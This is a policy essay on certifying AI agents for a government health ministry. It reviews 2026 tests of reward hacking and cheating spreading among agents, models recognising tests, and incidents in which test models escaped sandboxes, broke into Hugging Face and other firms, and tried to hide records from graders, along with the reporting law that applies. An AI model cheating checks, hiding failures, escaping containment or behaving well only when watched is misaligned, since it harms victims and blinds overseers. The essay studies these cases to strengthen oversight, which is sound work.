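Later work is more worrying for a health ministry. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice. In some models, up to 40 percent of answers were misaligned, and even a small model with half a billion parameters was affected. The same year, OpenAI researchers led by Miles Wang found that further training on a few hundred good examples could largely restore a model's behavior. Repair may therefore take little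 data, provided somebody notices the problem.

These experiments used deliberately bad data and models that are now old. A ministry's records will contain errors, but most will be sound, so the effect should be weaker and may not appear at all. But in 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning even on ordinary, well-meant examples could weaken a model's refusals, although less than fine-tuning on harmful ones.

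Training on 6,000 examples is far too little to trigger the European rule on modified models, so the assessor should repeat the adherence tests after any fine-tuning, including tests unrelated to the fine-tuning's purpose. A ministry can avoid much of the risk from fine-tuning by putting its benefit rules in the agent's instructions or in a database the agent consults, and fine-tuning only where that isn't enough.

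### The American rule on "unbiased" models

The United States sets behavioral requirements for models it buys itself. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed both the order behind the exports program and Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The latter requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

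The White House budget office's guidance, published in December 2025, relies mostly on documents and does not set a pass mark. Agencies must obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, a model or system card, and materials for users, and users must have a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about training, bias evaluations and changes by third parties. Under the order, if a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model.

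Critics object that the order is not neutral, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. The objection is serious because an administration with different politics could keep the wording and change the example, and developers would then have to satisfy a new definition of bias. The best reply is that vendors can comply largely through disclosure, so officials don't have to decide whether each answer is neutral. A purchase under the rule is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

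A test Anthropic ran in November 2025 partly answers another objection, that nobody can measure neutrality. The company gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions and compared how fully they helped each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 percent of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97 percent and Llama 4 in 66 percent. Anthropic designed and graded its own test, but other developers can repeat it. The test dealt mainly with American politics, so a good score would not show that a model is fair to both sides of a land dispute in Indonesia.

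A last concern is government pressure on what private companies let their models say. Lawfare identifies AI constitutions as a possible route for governments to intervene in developers' choice of values. Supporters of the order can answer that any buyer may specify what it buys, and that a developer can keep a different version for other customers. I find this less persuasive because the government is a large customer, and a developer may find it easier to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version.

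### Whose values a certificate may fix

The argument that every buyer may specify what it buys also applies to foreign governments. If the US government may demand a model that fits its idea of neutrality, it is hard to see why a foreign health ministry may not demand one that fits its own.

There is still a case for certifying the exporter's values. Some countries want American models partly because they expect them to discuss politics more freely than Chinese ones, and a certificate that allowed every local restriction would not protect that advantage. But the American values being certified would partly be those of the current administration, as the order shows. A foreign ministry that bought a certified model would be relying on a standard that could change after a US election, in which its citizens cannot vote.

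The buyer's values have a better claim on local matters. The ministry should decide how formally the agent addresses pensioners, how it explains benefit law, and whether it may recommend a private clinic. That claim is weaker when the government wants to use the agent against the people who depend on it, because they didn't choose the supplier and usually can't go to another ministry. An American certifier can respect a country's sovereignty and still refuse to endorse an agent that lies to claimants about their right to appeal.

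A short, common set of minimum requirements would avoid most of these disputes. The three specifications suggest some candidates: no serious help with weapons of mass destruction, no resistance to shutdown by authorized people, and no obedience to instructions hidden in documents. The set could also require that the agent not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Few governments would openly object to any of these.

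Agreement among three American companies is weak evidence of a worldwide consensus. Someone also has to define terms such as "authorized people", which might mean the ministry, the developer or a court. A minimum standard drawn up with several importing countries would have more legitimacy, but it would take longer to write and would probably contain fewer requirements. It might well omit political speech, the subject on which buyers and exporters differ most. On that subject, the most a common standard can achieve may be a requirement to tell users when the agent is withholding something on a government's orders. Governments that want their censorship to go unnoticed would dislike even that.

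### Certifying the content or the process

A certifier could avoid judging values by checking only that the developer publishes a specification, that the model follows it, and that customers are told about changes. This works for any country's model and leaves the choice of values to buyers, who can read the specification before they sign.

A bad specification can pass. One that told the model to obey its operator in everything, including deceiving claimants, would meet all three conditions if the model complied. This kind of certificate also gives developers a reason to write vague specifications, because precise rules give the assessor many ways to find a violation, while a promise only to be "helpful and responsible" is almost impossible to fail. A company could therefore improve its results by deleting its most useful clauses.

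Certifying a specification's content has the opposite weakness, because a well-worded document can pass without any test of whether models adhere to it. Microsoft's draft has firm language on shutdown and would do well in a review of its text, although the company was not yet using it to train any model.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a relatively small set of rules that nobody outside the company can override and a larger set of defaults that customers can change. A certifier could adopt a similar structure by fixing the content of a few hard rules and requiring only that the developer take a clear position on everything else. For example, the specification would have to state whether the agent tells claimants why it refused them, but the certifier would not prescribe the answer. The EU Code already takes a step in this direction by requiring a description of a model's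 intended operation. To discourage vagueness, the certifier could reject any answer that an assessor can't turn into a test.

How much notice the ministry gets should depend on whether it can undo the change. If OpenAI altered a default about tone, the ministry could restore the old behavior in its own instructions, so same-day notice might be enough. But the ministry could not restore a root rule that OpenAI had removed, so such a change should count as significant even if the model's weights stay the same. The ministry should then have time to test the new version, or move to its fallback, before OpenAI withdraws the old one.

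## Alignment tests of the 2026 frontier models

Once an assessor has turned a specification's clauses into tests, a certificate can report how often a model violates those clauses. Developers and outside laboratories published many tests of this kind, called propensity evaluations, in late 2026. Some of the newest models seldom misbehaved in them, but the results depend heavily on how the testers define a failure, whether the agent works alone, and whether the model detects that it is being tested.

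### Anthropic's ratings of its Mythos models

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, it rated the risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes settings as low. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees and lists the system card's alignment tests, which cover honesty, bias in the model's own favor, reactions to impossible tasks, and attempts to leave a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a model can reach).

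The history of Mythos 5 is a reason for caution about such ratings. In June, Anthropic reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior in the model, similar to that of Opus 4.8. In August, Britain's AISI described a test in which it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI had given it internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers should not expect a rate of 21 percent. Still, nobody would have predicted this from the June finding alone. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of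 incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models

Each developer wrote its own tests, so a buyer can't use their figures to compare models. Gray Swan, a security startup, gives every model the same tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work without doing the work properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Such silence would also be serious at the health ministry, because if the claims agent can't find a medical letter and doesn't say so, its recommendation looks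 complete and the caseworker has no reason to check.

Gray Swan measures how often the agent cheats in each of 25 scenarios and averages the results. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
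| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google DeepMind's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so a certificate has to name the model as well as its maker. Buyers of packages built on open weights should be especially careful, because InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

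The average can hide a concentrated problem. An agent that cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 percent (20 ÷ 25). If that scenario resembled the ministry's work, 20 percent would be the relevant figure. A certificate based on such a benchmark should therefore list the results by scenario.

### What counts as cheating, and who notices

In July 2026 AISI published a study of five OpenAI and Anthropic models in hacking exercises. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model left the scope of the task or did something the rules prohibited. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked, and reading their reasoning did not reveal every case.

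UK AISI found the cheating with an automated monitor. Because the monitor can miss instances, UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. CAISI similarly warns that the figures from its review of old test records reflect what its tool detected rather than a model's actual behavior.

Tests can miss much of the cheating that models do. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) individually audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the successful attempts involved cheating, compared with an earlier study's estimate of 3.4 percent. Differences between the models tested may explain some of the gap, but a certificate that relied on the earlier figure could have been badly wrong. The strictest instructions Kouremetis tried cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when warned.

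Testers can detect cheating more reliably by building a known opportunity to cheat into the task, so that software can recognize when an agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a set of computer tasks. The ministry's test with damaged documents works the same way, because the log shows whether the agent opened a file that it reported as read. The method provides less evidence about shortcuts the tester did not plant.

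Testers can also count too many failures if their rules are unclear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but such a sharp change suggests that the original instruction was partly at fault for Astra's use of the program, though it is less of an excuse for Astra's failure to disclose it.

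### Cheating that spreads between agents

The ministry might run dozens of copies of its agent, each able to read the others' notes, but most propensity evaluations test one agent at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how they behave in teams. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

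OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7 percent of runs when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. The agents may have treated acceptance as permission, but they also seem to have learned a method that worked. Warnings were less effective when the system had already accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 82 percent of agents still cheated in that case, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

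Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents. In the next round, 11 percent of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 percent did. When honest agents gave warnings, the share was 12 percent.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid points out that another 2026 study found that Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

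The experiments were limited to programming problems, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The cheating also did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. Still, a model that looks safe alone can behave very differently in a team, so a certificate based on single-agent tests should not cover teams.

An assessor could test the agents in the arrangement the ministry plans to use. The assessor would plant an entry in the shared log claiming that every document had been checked, when one had never been opened, and mark the entry "accepted". The assessor would then count how many agents took the same shortcut. If many did, the ministry could withhold the "accepted" label until a separate check confirms the work.

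### How much a clean result proves

If the agent passes all *n* independent test runs, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives this bound, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
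| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But 300 runs without a failure cannot rule out 1,000 failures in 100,000 tasks, and lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

In real tests the bound is usually too low, because it assumes independent runs, but runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If an assessor runs 25 scenarios 12 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails, the 300 runs count as only 25 independent runs and the bound rises to about 11 percent. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 46 (300 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.5)), and the bound is about 6 percent.

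Failures can also cluster during use. One accepted shortcut in a shared log might produce hundreds of bad recommendations in a week, so the ministry shouldn't assume failures will be spread evenly over the year.

Imperfect detection also weakens the result. If the monitor catches only 60 percent of failures, 300 clean runs give a bound of about 1.7 percent instead of 1 percent. Selective reporting weakens it more. A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of 300 clean runs, so a developer that tested 20 equally flawed versions would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one passing, and could submit that one.

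The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same way on both. Evaluation awareness could make the second assumption false.

### Tests that the model recognizes

A model can notice clues that it is being tested, such as implausible names, an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, or a database with only six patients. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's investigations found that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were the most situationally aware of its recent models.

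If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, a clean result reveals little. Suppose a model completes 300 runs without a failure but suspects a test in 270 of them. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they put its failure rate in such runs below about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A model that failed one in 20 tasks it did not suspect were tests would still have a 21 percent chance of passing all 30.

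In the worst case, a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. A model can also suspect a test and act exactly as it would have anyway, as Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to do. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity could largely be used to distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behavior had so far been modest. Models may also suspect a test during real work, in which case some of their good test behavior should carry over.

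The evidence on Mythos 5.2 is less reassuring. For one measure in its system card, which cheema quotes, investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, they linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The card offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, an assessor can't tell how far to discount a good score.

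### Realistic tests, internal evidence and data from use

More realistic tests are the most direct remedy. The assessor could use old claims with the names changed, the ministry's real forms and tools, and a copy of its database. To check whether the tests are realistic, it could give the agent a mixed set of 200 test claims and 200 real ones and ask which are tests. If the agent got about half right, it probably could not tell them apart, at least when asked.

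Realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI's exercise with Mythos 5 included access to the open internet, which allowed the model to affect real people. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. An assessor of the claims agent would similarly have to make sure that a refusal issued during a test never reached a patient.

When tests aren't realistic enough, evidence from inside the model can help. In April 2026, Anthropic measured Claude Mythos Preview's unstated awareness of being evaluated and tested what happened when researchers suppressed it. If an agent cheats more often after such a change, its earlier good behavior depended partly on recognizing the test. However, researchers may suppress the wrong thing or disturb the model in other ways. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a ministry with a closed model doesn't have.

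Data from real use avoids much of the problem, because most of the tasks are not tests. But a low rate can mislead if it is measured per completion, which is a single response from the model. Suppose a developer finds that its model cheats in 0.01 percent of completions. One benefit claim might take 50 completions, so up to 0.5 percent of claims could involve cheating, or up to 1,000 of the ministry's 200,000 valid claims a year. A certificate should therefore state the rate per finished task.

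Searches of such records can also miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this scan missed a set of transcripts containing another incident. The company found the set while assembling material to share with METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

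### Auditing the developer as well as the model

That discovery supports an argument that Brundage and colleagues made in their January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because tests of a single model miss risks from the company's hardware, security and decision-making. A model can also cause harm inside the company before anyone outside can buy it. When a company seeks a behavioral certificate, an auditor inside the company could find out whether it had tested 20 versions of the model and submitted only the one that passed, or had trained the model on the test questions.

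The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | A fuller picture of risks across the company |
| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions, with access to all relevant systems and processes | Stronger conclusions about the whole company |
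| AAL-4 | Enough access to test the company's own honesty | That the company has not seriously deceived the auditor |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet achievable. Depending on the level, auditors might need to examine the model's internals, read training and governance records, or interview staff.

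For tests of the model itself, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale with three access levels. At the lowest level, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they also get a limited view of its internal activity and substantial technical information. At the highest level, they have full access, including the ability to train the model further. The paper focuses on dangerous capabilities, but the same levels apply to tests of propensities. Only the upper two levels would let an assessor look for evaluation awareness that the model doesn't express.

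The time outside evaluators get with a model also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that two had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 through the same kind of interface customers use, with some additional information from Anthropic. It recorded its observations on September 23, almost seven weeks before the release, using a snapshot it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". An assessor would have to check whether findings about an early snapshot still held for the model on sale.

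An audit of the developer can't replace a test of the ministry's agent. The audit can show that the company takes failures to report obstacles seriously, but not that the agent reports obstacles when it reads a damaged form in the national language.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce assessors

Good behavioral tests take a lot of time because people have to check the results. If a reviewer needs 10 minutes for each of 3,000 runs, the review takes 500 hours. Software can shorten the review by selecting suspicious runs, but somebody still has to sample the rest to find out what it misses. Deeper access also takes up developers' staff time and can delay a release.

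One audit of a developer could serve every package that uses its models, so each consortium would pay only for tests of its own agent. Charnock and colleagues suggest using the lightest access level for minor updates and adopting standard terms so that companies and evaluators don't have to negotiate each time. The ministry can also set a looser bound for less serious harms. Wrongful refusals may justify 3,000 test runs, while 300 may be enough for an overly formal tone.

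Developers also have good reasons for secrecy, because an evaluator with full access could learn how they build their models or how to get past their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and point to protections used in other industries, such as supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire automatically. These should be enough for most training records, though a developer might reasonably refuse to let anyone copy the weights.

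Publication is harder, because buyers need conclusions they can trust without seeing all the evidence. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the findings, and would allow redacted public versions. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's review that autumn, so it seems wise to let the auditor make the final decision on whether a redacted report is still a fair account.

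The shortage of assessors is the hardest objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with several tiers and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They also want governments to write audits into their purchasing rules, with particularly strong requirements in health and defense, which would give firms a reason to train more auditors. But they acknowledge that rapid growth could lower quality. Few newly accredited American auditors would be able to read benefit claims in the ministry's language, so the importing country would have to train some of its own. Until there are enough auditors, a scheme should concentrate on agents that make or shape decisions about people and leave simple information services for later.

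### A pass, a rate or a body of evidence

A pass-or-fail result is easy to understand but leaves out too much. With a limit of 1 percent, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass Gray Swan's benchmark with a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, and GPT-6.2 Sol would fail with 1.1 percent. In 1,000 runs, that would be 8 cheats against 11, a difference that could easily be chance. The ministry also couldn't tell from a pass whether the agents worked alone or how often they recognized the test.

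At the other extreme, a developer could publish all its evidence and let readers judge. In its August risk report, Anthropic presents its case on misalignment as numbered claims and lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. An expert can check each claim, which is a great advantage over a single score, but few ministries have the staff to do this.

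The certificate should therefore state measured rates, with the conditions under which the assessor obtained them, and refer to a body of evidence that the assessor has read in full. It should use the word "pass" only for limits that the buyer and certifier set before the tests. For the claims agent, one entry might read:

- **Behavior:** fails to tell the caseworker about an unreadable document.
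- **Result:** 2 failures in 628 test claims; at 95 percent confidence, the rate is below about 1 percent.
- **Conditions:** the named model version, with the ministry's instructions, in the national language, in teams of 20 agents with a shared log.
- **Recognition of the test:** the agent voiced suspicion in 188 runs. Both failures were among the other 440, where the upper bound is about 1.4 percent.
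- **Not examined:** the training data and the model's internal activity.

The ministry would still have to decide whether to accept that rate. If 4,000 claims a year contained an unreadable document and the agent never suspected during real work that it was being tested, the higher bound would allow about 57 hidden omissions a year.

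## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and the duty to report incidents

A certificate describes how an agent behaved in tests. If the agent later fails, or its developer sees the same model fail somewhere else, the health ministry finds out only if somebody tells it. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI published an account the day after it found evidence of the intrusion, although probably no law required it to.

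### Who noticed what, and when

Hugging Face runs a public platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in a closed environment, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out onto the internet and took answers to the test from Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its customers.

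The dates below come from OpenAI's statement, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents gain wide access to Hugging Face's systems |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes a disclosure and says it has informed law enforcement; it does not know which model was responsible |
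| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its test environment |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company again |
| July 21 | OpenAI publishes its first statement |
| July 28 | OpenAI adds that the models also used four accounts on four other services |
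| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, alongside an outside review |

OpenAI's first statement credits its security team with discovering the activity internally. But according to the technical report, the internal alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and agents had triggered it through separate actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI therefore took nine days to connect its models to the intrusion, and for part of that time it was asking Hugging Face whether it was a victim.

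Neither company could have written a complete report alone. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but could not identify the model. OpenAI had the agents' files but didn't know whose systems the agents had entered. The companies connected the two cases when Hugging Face recognized credentials that it had already replaced. A common body that received reports from both companies might have connected them sooner.

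Hugging Face's disclosure was also useful to other organizations. The company advised users to replace their access tokens and warned that commercial models had refused to analyze the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. The ministry's technicians could face the same refusals during an attack on a hospital.

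OpenAI let two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, review its models' behavior. The news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board, and 700 joined the attack. The reviewers could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. The review is good evidence about the models, but it can't show whether OpenAI should have acted earlier.

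### Meta's disclosure and the word "rogue"

Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, the firm it had hired for the test. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes Meta's statement as very brief and vague, and notes that it did not name the victim. A setup error had given Meta's model internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had found their own way out (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

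Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began a review after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had hacked three organizations. According to Willison (2026), Google knew in July of three similar cases involving Gemini but disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google explained that its model had caused no harm and had stopped once it recognized a real company.

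Many news reports described these models as "going rogue", a phrase that appears in B360's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski object that the phrase shifts responsibility away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complex paths through a computer system. Willison prefers the term "accidental cyberattack" in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026).

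Woodward and Rogoyski are right about responsibility, but they are too generous to the models. OpenAI had asked for working attacks on specified software, not stolen answers, and its technical report describes how the models tried to erase or alter records to hide the cheating from automated graders. Still, "rogue" suggests a stable wish to escape, for which there is little evidence. Some of the test's tasks may also be impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The ministry could put its claims agent in a similar position by rewarding it for finishing every claim, including those with unreadable documents.

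A reporting rule shouldn't depend on the outcome of this argument. If a company has to report only when a model has gone rogue or deceived someone, it can spend weeks deciding whether that happened.

### The rules in force

Five sets of rules could apply to an incident involving an exported package. Four are already in effect, and the fifth, New York's RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

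| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to report | Disputed for unreleased models |
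| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Only some deception by a model | Some deception counts; summaries of internal risk assessments are due every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition as SB 53 | 72 hours | State office in the Department of Financial Services | As in SB 53 | Some deception counts |
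| FedRAMP | Incident that harms or imminently threatens a certified cloud service | One hour under the older procedure; 15 minutes for some incidents under the 2026 rules | Affected agencies, FedRAMP and the US cybersecurity agency | Imminent threats only | Only if it affects the certified service |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Significant incident at a covered organization, such as a cloud host, hospital or ministry | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National authority or response team | Voluntary | Only if it affects a covered service |

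The AI laws place the duty to report on the developer, while the security rules place it on the organization whose service is at risk. Under NIS2, a company may have to report a break-in to its own systems, but it generally doesn't have to report one that its model carried out elsewhere, unless its own services are also affected.

The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to preempt them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Mission Local. In August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal disclosure duties covering tests of frontier models. A federal law could add such duties or remove the states' duties without replacing them, so an export certificate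 should contain its own reporting clause instead of referring to SB 53.

### Whether the rules covered the intrusion

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which must be reported only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

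When they wrote in July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide anything. The company's August report gave evidence that they had, although the attempts didn't affect the records its monitors relied on. On August 10, before that report came out, an official of California's emergency office told lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The decision may have been right, because the link to a catastrophe remains weak. But officials made it before the most relevant evidence was public, and a reporting law is supposed to get them that evidence. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

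It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act required a report. The Act's reporting duty begins once a model is on the market, and the research model that did most of the damage was never for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also ran code on Hugging Face's systems and copied private data, though in a test configuration. It is also uncertain whether the harm was serious enough to trigger the duty. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) treats the breach as direct harm to property, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

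OpenAI's other reports to Brussels show no consistent threshold for reporting. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to one another. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or a regulator, found the posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company reported the incident although nobody had shown measurable harm, and the Commission would not say when it received the report. Yet according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate case known as "RubyGems".

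Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures about the summer's incidents insufficient. The office could open formal cases in December or January, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Those cases may settle whether the AI Act covers models that are still in testing, which lawyers dispute.

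FedRAMP probably did not apply, because the test environment seems to have been separate from OpenAI's certified ChatGPT service. If NIS2 covers Hugging Face, any duty to report under the directive would have fallen on that company.

Shorter deadlines would have made little difference. If all the AI rules had applied and the reporting periods had begun on July 20, a report would have been due on July 23 in New York, July 25 in the EU and August 4 in California. OpenAI made its public statement before all three dates. The larger problems were that nobody at the company had connected its agents to the intrusion earlier, and that the legal triggers for reporting were so narrow.

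### Reports of near misses

The August report revealed that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, weeks before the intrusion (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). If the company had reported this activity as a near miss, an outside expert could have asked whether its test environments were properly closed before it ran a hacking test with the filters off. This might not have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI believed the environment was secure, but the company would have had to explain why it believed that.

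A shared report in May would also have helped other developers. Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and the report could have prompted that search two months earlier.

Near misses are also more useful for a certificate than serious incidents alone, because they are more common and have not yet harmed anyone. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI acknowledged in September that the industry needed standards for reporting misalignment incidents, and promised a framework within weeks. A developer's own framework would help, but the developer could change it without asking the ministry.

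### A developer, a host and a victim in three countries

Suppose the ministry's agent uses a model from a California developer and runs in a data center in a neighboring country. While looking for a missing prescription, it guesses a password and accesses the records of a pharmacy chain in a third country. None of the three countries is in the European Union.

The developer has to report the incident to California only if someone is hurt or the agent's deception meets the test in SB 53. The host's systems worked normally, so it may have no security breach to report. The pharmacy chain may have to tell its national authority about the stolen records, but it doesn't know where the intruder came from. The American exports program does not require the consortium to tell anyone. Each party could therefore obey the law while the ministry kept using the agent.

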